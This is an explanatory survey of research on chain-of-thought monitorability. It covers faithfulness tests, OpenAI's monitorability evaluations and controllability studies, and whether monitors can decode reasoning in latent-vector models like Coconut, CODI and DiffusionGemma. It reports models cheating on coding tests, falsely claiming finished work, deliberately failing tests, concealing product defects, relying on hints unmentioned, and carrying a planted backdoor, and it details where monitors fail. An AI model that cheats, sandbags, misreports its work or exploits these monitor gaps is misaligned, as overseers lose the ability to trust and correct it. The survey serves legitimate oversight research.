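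Experiments can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. Researchers cut the reasoning off at successive points, let the model continue many times from each point, and check whether each added passage changes the probability of the final answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to two open models from OpenAI. On graduate-level science questions, 41.9 percent of the larger model's chains of thought contained at least one passage that clearly shifted the probability by more than ten percentage points. On ethical judgements, 15 percent of the smaller model's did. Some of the remaining chains may have influenced the answer too gradually for the test to detect, but many probably made no difference.

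Levy and colleagues describe reasoning tokens as stored state, meaning the information the next step needs to continue. A chess position is state in this sense. It contains almost everything a player needs to choose the next move, but many different games could have led to it, and it does not record why anyone moved a piece. This description explains how written reasoning can be essential to an answer and still reveal little about how the model got there. It does not establish that models actually write this way, since a model could also store its state in plain, informative English.

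Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, conclude that nobody should treat a chain of thought as an adequate explanation without further checks. They call it faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and it includes all the relevant causes of the answer. Models often fail this standard. In one example, a model writes that the longest side of a triangle is 16 cm, then uses the correct value, 13 cm, when adding up the sides, without mentioning the correction. Barez and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of recent papers using chain of thought present it as a way to interpret models, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

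METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) instead examines whether the text contains enough information for a developer to monitor a model. METR, which evaluates AI models, first repeated the Anthropic test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same results within the margin of error. It then replaced the multiple-choice questions with maths problems that the models could not solve, and wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One clue was a fake record of a software change that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056.

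METR measured how well each model could work out each clue without writing anything. Among 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, it found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. METR also built a detector that was given the problem and the model's output but not the clue. The detector flagged 99.3 percent of the runs in which a model had used a clue and cleared 96.2 percent of the others. Models often failed to mention the easiest clues, but the detector did almost as well on those, presumably because the working the models showed did not lead to the answer they gave.

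Barez and colleagues and METR disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. A doctor who relies on a model's explanation of a diagnosis needs the actual reasons, because an omitted bias could harm the patient. A monitor only has to recognise certain kinds of behaviour, so gaps in the reasoning may not matter. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that skips "2 × 2 = 4" during a long multiplication. The text is not fully faithful, but any monitor that can do basic multiplication can still follow it.

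METR's result applies only to reasoning that a model has to write out, and a more capable model may be able to use the same clues without writing out its reasoning. METR also used an artificial prompt that pushed models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85 percent of the time. The prompt may also have made the models more likely to mention the clues.

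### OpenAI's monitorability tests

Clues in maths problems are a narrow test. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a suite of 13 evaluations with 24 test environments. They use three methods to establish what a monitor ought to find:

- **Intervention:** Evaluators add a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case, for example, and ask the monitor whether it influenced the answer.
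- **Process:** Experts choose problems that have only a few known solutions, and the monitor looks for signs of one of them. One problem asks for the speed of a muon that travels 1,000 metres in a lifetime of two millionths of a second. Simply dividing distance by time gives a speed faster than light, so a correct answer must use relativity.
- **Outcome property:** Evaluators check the result itself. If a programming task is impossible and the model's code passes the tests anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should find evidence of this.

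The score multiplies the true positive rate, the share of real cases that the monitor flags, by the true negative rate, the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone:

Score = TPR × TNR

Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and behaves honestly in 100 others. A monitor that flags 90 of the cheating runs and 20 of the honest ones scores 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. Flipping a coin would score 0.25, and flagging everything would score zero. METR's detector would score about 0.96 on METR's own data.

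Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, chose this score because it does not depend on how often a model misbehaves, so evaluators can compare models that misbehave at different rates. But the score does not show how many alarms will be false. With 10,000 honest runs instead of 100, the same monitor would still score 0.72 but would raise 2,000 false alarms along with its 90 correct ones. Guan and colleagues say that false alarms have not been a major problem when they monitor OpenAI's internal coding agents, though they give no figures.

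The calculation is more complicated for interventions, because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it picks that answer 25 percent of the time without the hint and 85 percent of the time with it. The hint must then account for at least 60 of every 85 such answers, or 71 percent. The real share could be higher, but nobody can tell which answers the hint caused, so a monitor that flags 71 percent of the hinted answers receives the maximum sensitivity score. Scores on these tests can therefore be too high.

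Across the suite, monitors that read only a model's reasoning, and so could not see what it had done, did much better than monitors that read only its actions and final answers. Monitors that saw everything generally did best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a partial exception, with relatively high scores from its actions and the lowest scores from its reasoning. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at interpreting the writing of other OpenAI models.

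Longer reasoning usually led to higher monitorability scores. OpenAI found that a small model that reasons at length can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. This takes more computing and sometimes gives slightly worse performance, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Asking a model afterwards whether it had done something wrong also helped monitoring, and its new chain of thought revealed more than its reply.

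The clearest failures came from tasks that required little reasoning. In one set of tests, some models claimed to have finished the job even though the tools they needed did not work. Such a lie takes no planning, and Guan and colleagues found cases where the reasoning showed no sign of it. Scores were also very low on a test of whether models side with the user in a moral dispute. The text was therefore least useful for overseeing simple lies and bias, which are likely to be far more common than the elaborate misconduct for which it was most useful.

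In April 2026, Guan and colleagues found a statistical error in the original results. The error had made one model's reasoning about deliberately failing a test seem harder to monitor late in training. By that stage the model had mostly stopped failing on purpose, and the analysis was counting ordinary mistakes as hidden intent. Their corrected method uses one part of the data to select the questions where the intervention had an effect and another part to calculate the score.

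### Whether models can control what they write

A chain of thought may be informative only because the model is unable to change it. Researchers call the ability to change it CoT controllability. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested this ability with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain words, or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the percentage of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

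The 13 models in the study scored between 0.1 and 15.4 percent. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control declined with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning. One small open model's score fell more than tenfold during such training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly.

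These results are encouraging for oversight, because a model that can't avoid a word when asked to is unlikely to be able to hide a plan. But following a formatting rule is only a proxy for concealment, and some forms of control may be easier than the ones OpenAI tested. METR also points out that developers train models to follow instructions in their answers, not in their reasoning. The low scores may therefore partly reflect a lack of practice, which a change in training could correct. OpenAI does not know why the scores were low or whether they will stay low, and the study predates GPT-6 Astra. According to Anwar and colleagues, Google DeepMind has since reported that Gemini 4 Argon usually writes out its reasoning but can omit information when told to.

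### Training the text to be informative

Ordinary training can make a chain of thought more or less revealing. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can make reasoning easier to monitor, although very hard problems bring little improvement. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose at first and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of one run. But *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training can make reasoning less revealing even when developers judge only the outputs.

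Anwar and colleagues propose training models directly to produce informative reasoning. They regard the chain of thought, much like the model's activations, as a representation that the model learns because it helps produce rewarded answers. Nothing in that process ensures that the text keeps the details a monitor needs.

Their theory, set out in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought, O the output, and Y the property that the monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats. Then:

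I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The left side is the information the reasoning gives about the output beyond what the prompt gives. The first term on the right is the part that concerns cheating, and the second is the rest, such as which variable names the program will use. Reading the reasoning cannot help with monitoring if the left side is zero, and it may not help even if the left side is large, because the reasoning may reveal only variable names.

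A developer rarely knows in advance which property will matter, so Anwar and colleagues train models to increase the left side. For each prompt, the model produces several chains of thought, each with its own output. A chain earns a reward if its output is more probable after that chain than it is on average across the group. For example, if a one-word answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others, the average is 0.3 and the reward is ln(0.8/0.3), about 0.98. If the answer were equally probable after all four chains, the reward would be zero. The method concentrates on the least informative chains. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain, which discourages it from inventing a private code.

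They tested the method on models whose reasoning had become less informative:

| Starting model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small coding model that cheated on tests | Runs with cheating | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| | Remaining cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| | False alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trained to conceal product defects | Runs denying a known defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
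| | Remaining denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Longer text does not explain the improvement in the coding model. When Anwar and colleagues rewarded length alone until the chains were about as long, the monitor caught only 3.9 percent of the cheating. They also applied the method to a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to reason briefly. The method recovered 56 percent of the lost monitorability on science questions while keeping 80 percent of the reduction in length, but only 24 percent on competition maths.

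The coding monitor still missed more than 60 percent of the remaining cheating, and Anwar and colleagues have not established whether the gains survive further training or determined attempts to evade the monitor. Their theory also assumes that the property of interest depends only on the output and perhaps the prompt, which is not true of a motive. If a model fails a test on purpose, someone could predict the wrong answer perfectly from its reasoning without learning that the failure was deliberate.

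Even so, the experiment with GPT-OSS-120B is strong evidence that a model's tokens are readable because of training, not simply because they are tokens. The training changed only the model's weights. Its layers, vocabulary and opaque serial depth stayed the same, as did the point where it turned activations into tokens, yet the share of deceptive replies that a monitor could catch more than doubled. Tokens do have an advantage in readability, because models learn to use them from human writing, but a developer who relies on that advantage has to measure it again whenever training changes the model.

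## Coconut and CODI, models that reason in vectors instead of words

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative, or remove it entirely. Models trained with Coconut or CODI pass vectors from one reasoning step to the next and write nothing until they answer. These models are small, but researchers can train the same base model to reason in text or in vectors and compare the two directly to see what an overseer loses.

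### How Coconut works

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, which stands for "chain of continuous thought". After each forward pass, an ordinary model draws a token and uses that token's own vector as the next input. Coconut skips the token and uses the last layer's vector, h, instead:

Ordinary model: h → scores → sampled token → vector for that token → next pass

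Coconut: h → next pass

A marker after the question switches the model into this mode. After a fixed number of vectors, a second marker switches it back, and the model writes its answer as usual.

A pretrained model has never received such inputs, so Hao and colleagues introduce them in stages. One of their training problems concerns a man who cuts his grass to 2 inches. The grass grows half an inch a month, and whenever it reaches 4 inches he pays $100 for another cut. The written solution to what he pays per year has four steps: 4 − 2 = 2, 2 / 0.5 = 4, 12 / 4 = 3 and 100 × 3 = 300. Training then goes as follows:

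1. The model learns to write all four steps and the answer.
2. Two vectors replace the first step, and the model still has to write the other three.
3. Four vectors replace the first two steps, and then six replace the first three.
4. The six vectors stay, and all the remaining written steps disappear.

At each stage, training counts only errors in the words that come after the vectors. It therefore rewards the first two vectors for making the later steps more probable, not for containing the number 2, so the model can learn a representation that works better for it than language does.

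The model doesn't sample tokens in this mode, so backpropagation runs directly through the vectors. Sheffield and colleagues' rule for readable points excludes points where this happens.

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Their tests included GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, and ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. In ProsQA, the model has to find a path from, say, "Tom is a terpus" to "Tom is a lempus" among many dead ends.

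| How the model was trained and used | GSM8k accuracy | ProsQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Stages, but no vectors | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Stages, with blank "pause" tokens for vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |

On maths, Coconut was twice as accurate as a model that answered at once, but less accurate than one that wrote out its steps. On ProsQA, it did far better than written reasoning. Hao and colleagues think a vector can hold several possible paths at once, while a written chain has to commit to one. They made the model switch to words after one or two vectors and looked at the probabilities of the possible next steps. In one puzzle, the leading candidate after one vector had a probability of only 0.33. After two, the model gave 0.87 to a category on a different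 branch.

The last two rows of the table suggest that nearly all of the gain on ProsQA came from the training, since a model that went through the same stages with no vectors reached 95.5 percent. Coconut also helped larger models less. It raised GSM8k accuracy from 26.0 to 31.7 percent for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and from 42.2 to 43.6 percent for one with 8 billion.

### How CODI works

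Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, suspected that Coconut models forget earlier lessons as they move through the stages. CODI has only one stage, in which a single model learns two tasks side by side. In the "teacher" task, it writes out the steps and then the answer. In the "student" task, it produces six vectors and then the answer. Training also pulls the student's activations towards the teacher's at one position, the colon in "The answer is:", where the model has finished reasoning and is about to answer. The quantity that training reduces is:

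Loss = α · L_teacher + β · L_student + γ · L_match

L_match = (1/M) · Σ |h_teacher − h_student|, summed over the M layers

The first two terms penalise wrong words in each task, and α, β and γ set how much each term counts. The third term measures the distance between the two sets of activations at the colon. If a layer had only two numbers, 0.5 and −1.0 for the teacher and 0.3 and −0.6 for the student, it would contribute 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 to the sum. Training treats the teacher's numbers as fixed in this term, so it adjusts only the student's.

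Shen and colleagues leave the last written step out of the training data. Otherwise the teacher could copy the answer from that step, and its activations at the colon would contain little about the reasoning. The six vectors have no target of their own and only have to produce the right activations at the colon.

With GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7 percent on GSM8k, almost the same as writing out the steps (44.1 percent), and ran about 2.7 times as fast. With Llama 3.2 1B, it scored 55.6 percent, compared with 61.6 percent for writing out the steps and 30.9 percent for answering immediately.

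### Why capacity is not use

Advocates of latent reasoning often point to how much information a vector can hold. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits. A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits, as much as about 3,900 such tokens.

Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, state the comparison for a whole chain of reasoning:

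Written reasoning: at most N · log₂|V| bits

Latent reasoning: at most T · g · d · B bits

Here N is the number of tokens and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. T is the number of reasoning steps, g is the number of vectors per step, d is the number of entries in each vector, and B is the number of bits the model can reliably use in each entry. B may be well below 16, because a tiny change in one entry often has no effect on what the model does later.

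The results for GPT-2 show that these limits are a poor guide to performance. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the 25 tokens of an average written solution carry at most 390 bits. Coconut's six vectors of 768 numbers each can hold 73,728 bits, even at 16 bits per number. Coconut solved fewer problems than GPT-2 did with written solutions, despite having nearly 190 times the capacity.

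The comparison also makes dropping tokens look like a bigger change than it is, because an ordinary transformer already carries vectors forward in its attention cache. Coconut changes only what passes from the top layer back to the bottom, replacing a token with a vector.

A model sends information through that route only if training teaches it to, and Chen and colleagues found that training on answers alone was not enough. With this training, their GPT-2 models that reasoned in vectors scored at most 18.3 percent on GSM8k, compared with 18.7 percent for a model without vectors. Most of the training signal reached the first vector and very little reached the later ones, which drifted away from the model's representations of words. Training in stages, as in Coconut, raised accuracy to 31.2 percent. Adding a decoder to reconstruct each written step from its vectors raised it to 39.1 percent,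 close to the 43.1 percent for written reasoning.

The training objective also affects what a vector keeps. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that Coconut's staged training is equivalent to a known problem in information theory, that of compressing the past while keeping whatever helps to predict the future. Training therefore favors keeping an intermediate result that a later step needs, but not information about why the model chose that step, even though the vector has tens of thousands of bits to spare.

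### A formal comparison

In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (ICML 2026 machine-learning conference), Xu and Sato (2025) prove that each form of reasoning has an advantage over the other. They represent a problem as a network of small calculations, like a circuit.

A knockout tournament with 1,024 players has 1,023 matches but only ten rounds. A model that writes down one result per token needs about 1,023 steps to find the winner. A latent model can store the results of a whole round in one vector and work out the next round in a single pass, so it needs about ten steps. The vector must be wide enough to hold a whole round, so in Xu and Sato's proof the model gets larger as the problem does.

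Let n be the length of the input and TCᵏ the class of problems solvable by circuits with majority gates, polynomial size and a depth of about (log n)ᵏ. With about (log n)ᵏ steps, latent reasoning can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, while written reasoning can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. This puts written reasoning at a disadvantage only if TCᵏ is larger than TCᵏ⁻¹, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved.

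The advantage of written reasoning comes from sampling. Counting all the solutions to a problem exactly can take far too long, but an algorithm that makes random choices can sometimes estimate the number quickly. Xu and Sato use a standard definition of a good estimate. For a true count f(x), an estimate f̂(x), and any ε and δ above zero, the algorithm must satisfy

Pr[(1 − ε)·f(x) ≤ f̂(x) ≤ (1 + ε)·f(x)] ≥ 1 − δ

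in a time that is polynomial in the length of x, 1/ε and log(1/δ). With ε = 0.05 and a true count of one million, the estimate must fall between 950,000 and 1,050,000, except in a fraction δ of runs.

A model that reasons in sampled tokens makes a random choice at each one, so it can run a randomized algorithm. Coconut computes its vectors from the question without any randomness. If some counting problems have a fast randomized method of estimation but no fast deterministic one, written reasoning can solve problems that latent reasoning can't. Xu and Sato have to assume that such problems exist, but many complexity theorists suspect that every efficient randomized algorithm has an efficient deterministic counterpart.

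The experiments used looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, because Coconut was harder to train. On arithmetic expressions, four loops gave 99.4 percent accuracy, while 64 written steps gave 82.5 percent. On edit distance, which measures how many changes it takes to turn one string into another, written reasoning did slightly better, reaching 94.8 percent after 64 steps compared with 90.7 percent after eight loops.

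The first advantage is a difference in speed, since a model that writes enough steps can do what the latent model did in parallel. The second may be a difference in kind, but it comes from randomness rather than words. A designer could feed a random number into each latent step, and a model that sampled tokens from a private code would be just as good at counting as one that wrote English. Neither theorem gives an overseer a reason to draw the line at tokens.

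### Whether the models need their vectors

If a model barely uses its latent vectors, decoding them reveals little about how it reached its answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, therefore began by checking whether models used them. They trained GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B with Coconut and with CODI on GSM8k, ProsQA and a simpler logic dataset called PrOntoQA. They gave each model six vectors, forced it to answer after zero, one, two or more of them, and recorded the point after which its answer no longer changed.

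On the two logic datasets, the latent models' answers settled after 0 to 4 percent of the latent reasoning on average, so the models almost always gave the same answer with no vectors. Models that wrote out their steps needed 47 to 98 percent of those steps. These results make it unlikely that Coconut solves ProsQA by searching many paths in its vectors, although it could do some searching while it reads the question. On GSM8k, the latent models needed 23 to 69 percent of their vectors.

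Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could each answer immediately, after written steps or after vectors. All three modes share the same weights and training data, so any difference in accuracy must come from the reasoning itself. On the logic datasets, accuracy with vectors was within about 0.4 percentage points of accuracy with immediate answers. On GSM8k, vectors changed accuracy by −2.4 to +5.9 points compared with answering immediately, while written steps added 9 to 30 points. A model trained always to use vectors may come to depend on them, but one also trained to answer immediately does nearly as well without them.

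This affects how we should interpret the studies of decoding and monitoring. If a model's vectors contribute little to its reasoning, most of that reasoning happens inside ordinary forward passes, as it does in a standard transformer that answers without a chain of thought.

### What researchers can decode

For GSM8k, where the vectors do matter, Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to read them. They multiplied each vector by the matrix that the model normally uses to score tokens, and kept the ten tokens with the highest scores. In one problem, Carmen does 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the model has to work out her total time. In a Coconut model, 30, 40 and 70 scored highest at three successive points in the latent reasoning, the order in which a person would calculate them.

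To check this at scale, a program worked backward from the answer through a known solution, looking for the numbers each step needed at earlier positions. In the GPT-2 Coconut model, it found the known solution in 54 percent of correctly answered problems. This rose to 65 percent when the program also accepted other valid solutions, and to 93 percent when it could use numbers from the question as well as from the vectors. For the other three models, it found a valid solution in 65 to 71 percent of correctly answered problems when it could use the question's numbers, but in only 8 to 17 percent when it could not. These models mostly stored the results of their calculations, not the numbers that went into them.

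Chance does not explain the matches. When the program looked for solutions to unrelated problems, the best of five random tries succeeded only 2 to 8 percent of the time. However, the program needed the right solution in advance, which an overseer often does not have. On problems that the models got wrong, it found a correct solution in only 24 to 36 percent of cases.

A second method, which doesn't require a known solution, starts with a guess about which calculation a vector contains. It then changes one number in the question and checks whether the vector changes to match. If Carmen solves 4 crosswords instead of 3, for example, the 30 should become 40. For the GPT-2 Coconut model, this produced a complete chain of steps for 93 percent of correct answers when each step had to pass only one of three checks, and for 67 percent when each step had to pass all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage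 points lower for wrong answers, where an explanation would have been most useful.

Other researchers tested more directly whether a CODI model relies on the numbers in its vectors. They used three-step problems. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 people, and then each member recruits 2 more, so the steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The model, based on Llama 3.2 1B, stored the 8 in its third vector and the 16 in its fifth. Replacing these with average vectors from other problems with the same intermediate values did not change accuracy. Using vectors from problems with different values lowered accuracy, and the model sometimes switched to the answer that the new value implied, much more often than with random vectors.

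In a further test, the researchers blurred the numbers in the question so that the model could no longer calculate from them, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Restoring the original vectors raised it to about 20 percent, compared with 55 percent for an intact question. Vectors from other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well. The model therefore used the intermediate values stored in the vectors, but it also did much of its calculation directly from the question.

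Brown-Cohen and colleagues' first test of readability is whether people can answer questions about the reasoning from what they read. Some of these vectors come closer to passing it than raw activations usually do. They are not tokens, so an overseer needs a tool to read them, but for simple arithmetic the tool often shows the correct intermediate steps.

### Monitoring with and without words

Noticing misconduct takes much more than decoding arithmetic. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compares how well monitors detect a model's reliance on a hint when it reasons in text and in vectors. The study used four versions of Llama 3.2 1B. One answered immediately, one wrote out its steps, and one used CODI. The fourth used SIM-CoT, which is CODI plus a decoder that learns to reconstruct each written step from one vector.

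The hint was a user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is 1020". A model counted as relying on it if it gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it:

Y = 1 if answer with hint ≠ answer without hint, and answer with hint = hinted answer; otherwise Y = 0

All the hints in the main tests were correct. Wrong hints would have made the task too easy, because a model rarely reaches a particular wrong answer by itself, and anyone who saw that answer would know it came from the hint.

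The original models did not follow the hints consistently. CODI's accuracy on GSM8k fell from 55.5 to 30.7 percent when the prompt included the correct answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained each model further on prompts with hints and saved intermediate versions that relied on hints to different degrees. By the end, CODI scored 94.5 percent with a hint and 54.4 percent without one.

The monitors were given only the run with the hint. Some read text, either what the model had written or a rough translation of its vectors into tokens, and others were probes that read the activations at the answer. The score is the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen case of reliance as more suspicious than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In each cell of the table, the first score is for the dataset the monitor was trained on and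 the second is for a new dataset of the same type. The first scores are calculated from the second scores and the drops that Ferreira and colleagues report.

| Task and evidence | Written steps | CODI | SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: text the model wrote | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.81, 0.78 |
| Maths: vectors turned into tokens | – | 0.89, 0.83 | 0.89, 0.79 |
| Maths: activations at the answer | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.90, 0.87 | 0.90, 0.85 |
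| Common sense: text the model wrote | 0.68, 0.64 | 0.78, 0.64 | 0.79, 0.62 |
| Common sense: vectors turned into tokens | – | 0.77, 0.63 | 0.77, 0.57 |
| Common sense: activations at the answer | 0.81, 0.76 | 0.91, 0.74 | 0.78, 0.53 |

On maths, written steps helped the monitor a lot, because a model that relied on a hint usually gave an answer that contradicted its last step. This happened 79 percent of the time when a model relied on the hint, compared with 4 percent otherwise. One model, for example, worked out that 16 / 20 × 100 = 80 and then answered 60. But a monitor that read the latent models' vectors as tokens, or read their activations, did nearly as well.

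On multiple-choice questions about common sense, written steps gave the monitor no advantage. Several answers can seem reasonable, so the model could write a plausible argument for the hinted answer. The reasoning didn't match the answer in only 26 percent of the cases where the model relied on the hint. To confirm that this explained the result, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the reasoning in those cases with text from unrelated questions, which created a mismatch every time. The monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

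They conclude that the type of task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the model reasons in words. This is evidence against treating the token output boundary as a sharp division, at least for hints and small models. It also extends the earlier finding that a model can write paragraphs without mentioning what influenced it. If the text omits the influence, the overseer loses little when the text is removed.

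However, the result has several weaknesses as a defence of latent reasoning. Because every hint was correct, a model relied on a hint only when it would otherwise have got the question wrong. A monitor could therefore score well by judging how hard the question was. This seems to have happened on maths, where a monitor that saw the questions and the model's answers but no reasoning scored about 0.87.

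The researchers also trained the probes and most of the text monitors on examples they had already labelled. A company looking for sabotage may have no labelled examples of it. Written reasoning then has an advantage that the overall comparison doesn't show, because an overseer can ask a new question about a text immediately but has to build a new probe for each property. When Ferreira and colleagues gave the written maths steps to Qwen3-14B, a language model with no special training for the task, it scored about 0.88. They tried nothing similar on the latent models.

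The trained monitors for latent models were also less reliable on unfamiliar questions. On common-sense questions, CODI's probe fell from 0.91 to 0.74 and SIM-CoT's from 0.78 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. The probe for written steps fell only from 0.81 to 0.76. SIM-CoT's built-in decoder did not help, because it translated every vector on these questions into the same uninformative phrase beginning with "People".

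*Ulterior Motives* (2026) describes a case closer to deception. Its Coconut-style model has a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the model reasons about social situations. In one condition, more than 91 percent of the model's outputs were moral although its vectors followed the misaligned pattern. Simple probes could still distinguish misaligned from benign reasoning using the vectors, even though the researchers had trained them only on conditions in which the model's behaviour differed too. The signal was strongest in the first few vectors. However, the researchers had planted the misalignment themselves and knew what to train the probes to find.

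### Whether larger models would stay decodable

Most of these experiments used models with about 124 million or 1 billion parameters, six vectors, and problems that take two or three steps. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced both methods on a model with 4 billion parameters, which is still small. These experiments don't show what an overseer could decode from a leading model that took thousands of latent steps to plan a cyberattack.

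The models' training is a bigger problem than their size. Coconut learns by replacing written steps with vectors one at a time, and CODI learns to match a version of itself that writes out its reasoning. Both kinds of training strongly encourage the model to store the same intermediate results that a person would write down. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that their success may result from this training, and that their tools may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining, with less influence from written language.

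Their results on model size are mixed. When they moved from GPT-2 to Llama 3.2 1B, the share of answers for which they could verify a chain of steps changed by at most 8 percentage points for CODI but fell by up to 49 points for Coconut. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the larger Coconut model may have been harder to decode because it used less of its latent reasoning.

Chen and colleagues argue, more hopefully, that latent reasoning has to be decodable to work. They trained a separate decoder to recover the written steps from the vectors of many GPT-2 models, and the models whose steps it recovered best were also the most accurate. But the most accurate models had been trained with a decoder of their own, and the test measured only how well the written steps could be recovered. A model that reasoned well without encoding those steps would have scored badly on decodability,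 and their experiments included no such model.

Training on answers alone fails to teach models to reason in vectors, which offers some protection for now. As long as developers need written solutions to teach this kind of reasoning, the vectors will probably keep some of the structure of those solutions. A method that worked from rewards alone would remove this link, and developers would no longer have written reasoning to check a decoder against.

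## DiffusionGemma, a model whose intermediate states can be counted either way

Coconut and CODI pass only vectors from one reasoning step to the next, so it is clear where their tokens stop. The line is harder to place in DiffusionGemma, an open-weight model that Google released in June 2026. Between steps, it passes on a draft of tokens, along with vectors calculated from its token predictions. Counting these intermediate states as readable lowers the bound on its opaque serial depth by a factor of about 26.

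### How a text diffusion model writes

Instead of writing one token at a time, a text diffusion model starts with a block of noise and revises the whole block repeatedly until it becomes text. DiffusionGemma's block, called a canvas, has 256 positions. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. The model reads the prompt and stores the results in its attention cache. The software fills the canvas with random tokens from a vocabulary of about 262,000.
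2. In one forward pass, the model assigns a probability to every token at every position. Each position can use information from all the others, including later ones.
3. The software draws a candidate token for each position. It accepts candidates where the model is most certain, until their combined uncertainty reaches a fixed budget, and puts new random tokens everywhere else.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model is nearly certain of the whole canvas and its top predictions have stopped changing. The limit is 48 rounds, but about 12 are usually enough.
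5. The finished canvas joins the text, and the model starts on the next one.

Google made DiffusionGemma by converting an ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, to generate text faster. DiffusionGemma produces about 1,500 tokens per second on a single H100 chip, roughly seven times as many as the original model, but it is less accurate on most benchmarks.

Drawing a single token discards the model's uncertainty, as *Simplex Diffusion Models* (2026) points out. If the model gives "9" a probability of 0.6 and "8" a probability of 0.4, the draft can hold only one of them. DiffusionGemma therefore also passes on a self-conditioning vector for each position:

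S = softmax(ℓ / τ) · W_E

Here ℓ is the list of scores for all tokens, and W_E is the table that holds one vector per token. The temperature τ falls from 0.8 towards 0.4 over the 48 possible rounds, which sharpens the probabilities. In the example, S is 0.6 times the vector for "9" plus 0.4 times the vector for "8". A small network transforms S, and the model adds the result to the vector of the draft token at that position.

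Much of the model's progress depends on these vectors. In *One Block Ahead*, Shen, Ku and colleagues (2026) had DiffusionGemma begin each canvas while it was still finishing the previous one, then varied which parts of this early work it could keep. Each early round saved 0.25 later rounds if the model kept only the draft tokens, and 0.32 if it kept only the vectors. With self-conditioning switched off during the early work, the saving fell to 0.02.

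The same experiments show that an early draft reveals little. In normal use, only about 5 percent of positions keep their token from the first round to the end, because the software replaces most tokens with random ones. If an overseer saved only the draft tokens, most of the record from the early rounds would be noise, even though it consisted entirely of tokens.

### Two depth bounds for one model

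In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind calculated opaque serial depth for a text of 256,000 tokens. They treated the prompt and the finished text as readable and did the calculation twice, once with the intermediate states also counted as readable and once without.

| Model | Depth bound | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
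| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states not readable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

If the intermediate states are readable, the longest unreadable path covers one round of revision. Otherwise it runs through all 48. The bound still does not rise 48-fold, because part of the path occurs only once. The two figures for DiffusionGemma differ by 584,445, which is 47 × 12,435, so they break down as follows:

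Readable: 11,136 + 12,435 = 23,571

Not readable: 11,136 + 48 × 12,435 = 608,016

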